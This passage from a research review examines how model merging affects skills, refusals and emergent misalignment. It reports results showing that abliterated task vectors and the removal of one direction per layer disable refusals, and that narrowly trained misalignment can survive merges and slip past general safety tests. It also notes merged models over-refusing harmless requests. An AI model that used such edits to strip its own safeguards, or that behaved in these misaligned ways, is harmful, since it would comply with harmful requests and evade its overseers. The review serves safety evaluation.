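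The papers also define failure differently. PRISM's math and code merge retains 56% on MATH-500, which is a 44% loss by Cao and colleagues' measure, but Lee and colleagues count it as repaired because it performs about as well as the base model on general tests. Conversely, an eight-way merge that loses only WNLI could easily look harmless on those tests. Most of Lee and colleagues' specialists had long further training, and some had moved so far from the base model that the merged model could hardly produce text. Cao and colleagues' specialists had learned narrow classification tasks, and most of their skills survived the merge.

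An experiment by Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, supports the emphasis on size. Zhu ran the same prompt through the base model, the base model with each of two task vectors, and the merged model. The interaction between the vectors at a given layer is what remains of the merged hidden state after adding up the separate effects:

$$h_{AB}-h_A-h_B+h_0$$

Zhu removed this interaction from merges of Qwen2.5 models, which recovered at most 4% of the lost skill in models with 7 billion weights and none in those with 1.5 billion. The damage came instead from each vector's separate effect, which grows with the merge coefficient. Hidden-state measures ranked merging methods correctly, while a measure of the interaction in the model's outputs didn't, which supports Cao and colleagues' choice to measure hidden states. Zhu tested only LoRA adapters of rank 16, and only one of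 the three training runs at the larger size met the criterion for collapse.

A single unusually long task vector can also harm a merge. *DisTaC* (2025) found that adding one reduced the performance of every method tested, by up to 14%, because the long vector dominates the direction of the result. In Rahamim and colleagues' LoRA collection, the adapters that merged worst had an average length of 1.15, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 for the rest. Among the rest, length was not clearly related to how well a skill survived. Very large weight changes seem to be enough to ruin a merge, but below that level other properties of the task determine what is lost.

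Someone planning a merge would therefore need both kinds of check. The length of the task vectors can signal that the merged model will break, and computing it takes a few minutes and no data. But it gives one number for the whole merge, so it can't identify which task will suffer. Hidden-state distances can rank the tasks within a group, but Cao and colleagues' rescaling assigns a similarity of zero to the most distant pair in every group, even a group that would merge without trouble.

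## When safe and unsafe behaviors survive a merge (2026)

The checks in the previous section can flag merges that will lose general ability or fail at a narrow task, but none of them measured refusals. Two papers from August and September 2026 studied how merging affects safe and unsafe behavior. One added a single new skill to models that already refuse harmful requests. The other tracked a harmful behavior through merges with harmless models and merges with equally harmful ones.

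### Adding one skill to a model that refuses

In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind LED-Merging, built 120 merges on three instruction-tuned base models. For each base they prepared two task vectors, one from a LoRA adapter trained on mathematics problems and one from a public abliterated copy of the base, edited so that it does not refuse requests. They added one vector at a time, using four merging methods and five coefficients from 0.2 to 1.0.

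They then gave each model 400 HarmBench requests and counted a reply as harmful only if two judge models agreed. The table shows the harmful-compliance rates for task arithmetic, in percent.

| | Base model | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B + math | 19.5 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B + math | 17.0 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Mistral-7B + math | 48.3 | 51.5 | 65.0 | 65.2 |
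| Qwen2.5-7B + abliterated | 19.5 | 26.8 | 46.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B + abliterated | 17.0 | 18.2 | 30.7 | 53.0 |
| Mistral-7B + abliterated | 48.3 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 65.2 |

The abliterated vector raised compliance steadily as the coefficient grew, as in the toy calculation where safety sits in the base model. The math vector did so only on Mistral, which already complied with almost half of the requests. Ma and colleagues conclude that adding a harmless skill weakens safety only when the base is weakly aligned. But Mistral is their only weakly aligned base, and harmless data could also weaken a strongly aligned one. An adapter trained on general instructions raised Qwen's compliance rate from 20% to 28%.

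The choice of method hardly mattered. For any given base, vector and coefficient, the four methods' scores differed by at most 3.5 percentage points. Ma and colleagues take this to mean that the task vector determines the outcome. But with only one task vector in each merge, TIES had no sign conflicts to resolve, and DARE's expected result was the same as without dropping. A linear merge of a base model with one specialist is identical to task arithmetic, yet scores for these two methods still differed by up to 2.6 points, so much of the 3.5-point difference may be noise. The experiment shows how refusals change as one task vector is scaled up, but not how the methods would compare when merging several specialists.

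At λ = 1, the task-arithmetic merge is the specialist itself. This makes the Llama result puzzling, because the same model's harmful-compliance rate more than doubled when Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned it on mathematics, though they used different training data, requests and judges. Neither experiment alone is enough to conclude that mathematics training is safe or unsafe.

### Why mathematics seemed to improve safety

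The drop from 17.0% to about 7.5% on Llama occurred even though nothing in the mathematics data trains a model to refuse. Ma and colleagues traced the drop mostly to requests for copyrighted text, which made up 13 of the 50 requests in a random subset they examined closely.

HarmBench normally scores requests for copyrighted text by checking whether the reply reproduces that text. Ma and colleagues instead used their two judge models, which assess whether the reply seems to comply. A model that makes up lyrics when asked for those of a real song could therefore be marked unsafe, even though it would pass HarmBench's own check.

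The official check flagged none of the copyright replies from the base models and the math merges, although the judges had flagged 21% of them. The judges had therefore counted violations that the base models hadn't committed, and the math merges produced fewer of these wrongly flagged replies. Most of the apparent safety gain was a change in how the models answered copyright requests, which prevented no real harm. The math vector probably had little effect on the safety of Qwen and Llama.

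### Passing a fixed test and resisting an attack

Ma and colleagues suspected that a merged model might still refuse direct requests but be less able to resist attacks. This would fit the argument by Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly affects the opening words of a reply. They therefore also attacked the models with published methods, and added three more base models. The table compares each base with its math merge, mostly at λ = 0.6. The attack columns are based on 50 requests per model.

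| | Base, direct | Merge, direct | Base, attacked | Merge, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 10 | 76 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8 | 14 | 54 | 70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 2 | 64 | 60 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 14 | 16 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 8 | – | 22–24 |

All five merges complied with 14% or less of the direct requests. Under attack, they complied with 14% to 70%, and the Gemma merge, which had looked safest, complied with 60%.

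There was little evidence that merging itself made the models easier to attack. The unmerged Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B models were at least as easy to attack as their merges, so the merges had inherited the weakness. Qwen2.5-14B may be an exception, since its merge complied with eight more of the 50 requests than its base did, but that difference could be due to chance.

Which models count as robust also depends on the attack. Under a different attack, the Phi-4-mini merge complied with 32% of requests and the Gemma merge with 4%. Ma and colleagues had decided in advance to report a general gap in compliance between direct requests and attacks only if it averaged more than 15 points with enough certainty. The gap was large on some bases and close to zero on others, so they concluded only that a low compliance rate on direct requests doesn't predict resistance to attack. A merge is unlikely to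 be more robust than its base, so it makes sense to test the base model under attack before merging.

### Projecting out the loss of refusals

Ma and colleagues also propose a repair, SubSafe-Merge, which removes the part of a task vector that acts on refusals. To find that part, they subtract an abliterated model's weights from the base model's, layer by layer, and apply the singular value decomposition described earlier. The strongest output directions of the difference form the columns of a matrix U. The merge then uses only what lies at right angles to them:

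$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\lambda\,(I-UU^{\top})\,\tau$$

If the refusal direction were a layer's first output, this would set the first row of the update to zero and leave the other rows unchanged.

A test on Qwen2.5-7B suggests that these directions matter for refusals. Removing only the strongest one from each layer of the base model raised its harmful-compliance rate from 20% to 64%, while its GSM8K accuracy fell from 80% to 79%. Like the pruning experiment by Wei and colleagues, the test shows that a small, targeted edit can disable refusals.

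The repair lowered compliance on the abliterated merges at λ = 0.6, from 46.0% to 18.2% on Qwen, from 30.7% to 18.0% on Llama and from 59.0% to 48.0% on Mistral. The new rates were all close to the base rates, and GSM8K accuracy stayed about the same.

These numbers are less impressive than they look. The abliterated vector came from the same editing recipe as the model that supplied the directions, and about 99% of its squared length lay along them. The projection therefore left only about 8% of the vector's length and nearly restored the base model. GSM8K accuracy held up because the vector had added no new skill for the projection to damage. A more useful test would use a specialist model that gained a skill and lost its refusals in the same training run.

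The repair had a much smaller effect with models from other sources. The next table shows merges with Qwen2.5-7B at λ = 0.6, where "overlap" is the share of the task vector's squared length that lies along the refusal directions. The base rate is 20%.

| Source of the task vector | Overlap | Merge | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abliterated, same recipe | 0.99 | 46 | 18 |
| Abliterated, another recipe | 0.32 | 62 | 42 |
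| Fine-tuned to stop refusing | 0.001 | 47 | 45 |
| General instruction data | 0.034 | 28 | 29 |

The third model complied with 63% of harmful requests before merging, yet its overlap was as low as the math vector's. A low overlap therefore doesn't show that a downloaded model is safe. It is also weak evidence about a skill, since eight directions out of several thousand would capture about 0.1% or 0.2% of a random vector too.

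The projection also can't make a merge more robust than its base. On Qwen, the repaired merge complied with 76% of requests under the attack in the earlier table, the same rate as the unmerged model. For comparison, Ma and colleagues adapted SafeMERGE's approach, which acts on whole layers, and got nearly the same results as with the projection, both on direct requests and under that attack.

### Emergent misalignment with two kinds of partner

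A merge can also carry over unwanted behavior. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. For example, a model that has learned to give reckless medical advice may start giving harmful answers to questions about boredom or marriage. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) tests the effects of merging such a model.

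They used published LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on either bad medical or risky financial advice. Each merge combined one of them with a second adapter:

$$\Delta W=(1-\lambda)\,\Delta W_1+\lambda\,\Delta W_2$$

Here λ is a mixing weight, so 0.5 means equal parts. Zhou and Rodolà usually rescaled the second adapter to the size of the first. A judge model then rated answers to eight general questions, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was harmful but coherent.

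The table shows the percentage of broad misalignment that survived merging. For merges of two misaligned models, 100% is the rate expected from a straight line between the two source models' rates, while for merges with a benign model, it is the rate of the misaligned model alone.

| Base and partner | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89 | 91 | 83 | 96 | 95 |
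| Qwen, benign partner | 78 | 62 | 37 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92 | 86 | 88 | 83 | 92 |
| Llama, benign partner | 77 | 45 | 19 | 5 | 1 |

Merging two misaligned adapters kept 83% to 96% of the misaligned behavior at every mixing weight up to 0.6, even though one adapter had learned from medical advice and the other from financial advice. Merging a misaligned adapter with a benign one in equal parts left about 1% of the behavior.

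A simple decomposition explains the difference. Suppose the two misaligned adapters share a component s that causes the broad behavior, and each has a component of its own, a or b. Then

$$(1-\lambda)(s+a)+\lambda(s+b)=s+(1-\lambda)\,a+\lambda\,b$$

The shared part stays at full strength and only the separate parts shrink. With a benign partner, s shrinks along with a. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives independent evidence for a shared part. Three published adapters for the same Qwen model, trained on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, shifted its internal activations in nearly the same direction. The similarity between these shifts was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters.

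### Broad misalignment fades first

Merging with a benign partner at λ = 0.4 leaves s at 60% of its strength, but only 10% of Qwen's broad misalignment survived. The behavior evidently falls off much faster than the weights do. The same merged model kept 37% of its narrow tendency to give harmful answers to medical questions.

Zhou and Rodolà compared the two behaviors in 28 combinations of adapter and mixing weight. The narrow behavior survived significantly better in 22 of them, and the other behavior did in none. Merging with two other benign adapters, one for mathematics and one for retrieval, produced the same pattern on Llama.

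A safety test can therefore miss the harm that remains after a merge. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers to 30% of general questions and harmful answers to 60% of medical ones. If the merge keeps 10% of the first rate and 37% of the second, the new rates are 3% and 22%. A tester who asks only general questions would see almost nothing wrong and miss the harmful medical answers. Finding them requires questions from the domain of the bad data, and someone merging a downloaded model may not know what that domain is.

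The margin depends on the partner's strength. When Zhou and Rodolà merged the retrieval adapter at its natural size, even a 10% share removed both the broad and the narrow behavior.

They argue that the difference arises because a model stores the narrow behavior more redundantly than the broad one. As evidence, they kept random subsets of an adapter's changes and deleted the rest, and the narrow behavior again survived better. But they don't describe rescaling the changes they kept, and without rescaling, keeping a random half is on average the same as halving the adapter. On Qwen, keeping half left 1% of the broad misalignment, the same as an equal mix with a benign adapter. The experiment may therefore be another test of dilution, and perhaps the broad behavior just requires a larger amount of the same change.

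Results from training fit that idea only loosely. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned models on insecure code and tested them at intervals. In the runs that became broadly misaligned, the models had on average learned 93% of the narrow task before the misalignment appeared. When the training data was bad medical advice, misalignment appeared after only 39%, so the narrow task and the broad misalignment can be much harder to separate.

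Emergent misalignment is also hard to measure reliably. Only two of the twelve open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code developed it consistently. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the misalignment depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. In one case, answer length largely explained why models appeared to recover almost at once when trained on good examples.

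### Which methods removed the most

Zhou and Rodolà also compared merging methods using a benign partner. The table shows the percentage of the broad and narrow behavior that survived at λ = 0.2.

| | Qwen, broad | Qwen, narrow | Llama, broad | Llama, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear merge | 55 | 70 | 44 | 69 |
| DARE | 56 | 76 | 43 | 69 |
| Magnitude pruning | 40 | 70 | 37 | 61 |
| DARE with TIES | 39 | 59 | 33 | 49 |
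| TIES | 26 | 50 | 14 | 36 |

The methods designed to resolve sign conflicts did the most damage to both behaviors, and somewhat more to the broad one. TIES removed the most, usually followed by TIES combined with DARE. DARE alone did about as little damage as a linear merge, as expected, since it leaves the average result unchanged.

Dilution may again explain some of that damage. If the software has already multiplied the changes by mixing weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the averaging step in TIES shrinks them again, by half. Zhou and Rodolà varied the method and the mixing weight but not the overall strength of the merge, so a larger coefficient might have restored both behaviors.

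### An ability that only joint training produced

In the third case, neither source model has much of the ability, but a model trained on both sets of data does. Zhou and Rodolà studied this case with activation oracles, which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues developed in *Activation Oracles* (2025). An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. In one test, the other models have learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, and the oracle, which was not trained on this task, has to name the word from their activations.

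Zhou and Rodolà merged one oracle trained on yes-or-no classification with another trained on questions about a model's instructions. On Qwen3-8B, the source oracles named the secret word at most 9.5% of the time, while a joint oracle trained on both kinds of data named it 23.7% of the time. Merged oracles scored between 6.2% and 12.6% across all the methods and weights tested. The best merge kept 84% of the joint oracle's improvement over guessing in classification, but only 53% of its accuracy in naming secret words.

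The explanation is geometric. Every weighted sum of two task vectors lies in the plane that they span. To see how close that plane comes to the joint oracle, Zhou and Rodolà looked for the best possible weights:

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\;\lVert\Delta W_{\text{joint}}-\alpha\,\Delta W_1-\beta\,\Delta W_2\rVert^2$$

The closest point in the plane accounted for 37% of the joint update's squared length on Qwen3-8B and 30% on Gemma-2-9B. These shares correspond to angles of about 53 and 57 degrees between the joint update and the plane. Weighting each part of the network separately raised the shares only to 40% and 33%. The two source updates were almost at right angles, so they weren't cancelling each other, and neither contained the part of the joint update outside the plane.

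With that missing part alone, the model named no secret words. Adding it gradually to the closest point in the plane raised accuracy almost linearly from 9.7% to 23.7%.

The angle alone doesn't prove that a merge must fail, because different weights can produce the same skill. Khan and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.42 between runs that learned from the same data with different random seeds, which means one run accounts for just 18% of another's squared length. It is stronger evidence that every merge Zhou and Rodolà tried failed, including merges made with TIES, which chooses changes weight by weight and can leave the plane.

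The oracles' apparent ability to read activations also calls for some caution. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that many apparent successes of the released Qwen3 oracles came from paraphrasing text near the activation instead of reading anything deeper. Zhou and Rodolà excluded prompts on which the base model already revealed the word, which removes the easiest cases.

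It is less clear whether harmful behavior can arise from joint training in the same way. Nadaf trained adapters on bad advice from four domains and compared their merge with one adapter trained on all four. Joint training raised the log-probability of a set of misaligned answers by 128.2, and the merge raised it by 115.6. But joint training on harmless data raised it by 115.2, so most of the increase did not come from the bad advice. When Nadaf measured the preference for misaligned over acceptable answers, the merge scored higher than the jointly trained adapter.

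### How far this applies to refusals

Unlike emergent misalignment, refusals are trained directly and may be part of the base model, in which case a merge doesn't dilute them. Zhou and Rodolà scored answers to ordinary questions and didn't test refusals of harmful requests, so a merged model could pass their test and still comply with such requests.

The effect of sharing should also hold when the safety training is in the specialists. This fits the 2024 merge by Aakanksha and colleagues, which stayed safe when every specialist had learned to refuse. There is no similar reason to expect refusals to fade before other skills, since refusals are also trained, and in MergeBench the choice of merging method affected safety about as much as it affected mathematics.

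In one experiment, refusals largely survived merging. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the small model Gemma-3-1B to refuse adversarial requests and another to grade medical requests by how harmful they are. The first copy refused 88% of adversarial requests, and merges that weighted the two copies equally refused 81% to 85%, but grading accuracy fell from 77% to at most 12.9%.

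Most of the difference probably comes from the size of the updates. The refusal specialist was trained on about 262,000 examples and the grader on about 9,000, and the refusal updates were four to five times as large in every layer. The two task vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they didn't point in opposite directions. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal specialist on 9,000 examples, a plain average kept 62% of its gain over the base model, down from 88%.

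But size can't be the whole explanation, because the plain average still graded only 10.5% of requests correctly after retraining. Guessing among the four grades would score about 25%, and the base model scored 0.3%, so the test partly measures whether a model answers with a grade at all. The merged models may still recognize harmful requests but refuse them instead of grading them. They also became too cautious, refusing 19% to 27% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the base model.

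The ranking of methods doesn't carry over either. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) merged one safety specialist with specialists for other skills, using models of up to 4 billion weights, and measured what share of HarmBench requests the merged model refused. TIES did best at up to 68.5%, followed by task arithmetic at up to 50% and plain averaging at no more than 25%. The top scores for TIES and task arithmetic came from specialists trained three times as long as standard. TIES can pass on a lone safety specialist's large changes undiluted, just as it kept A's change of 9 in the toy example.
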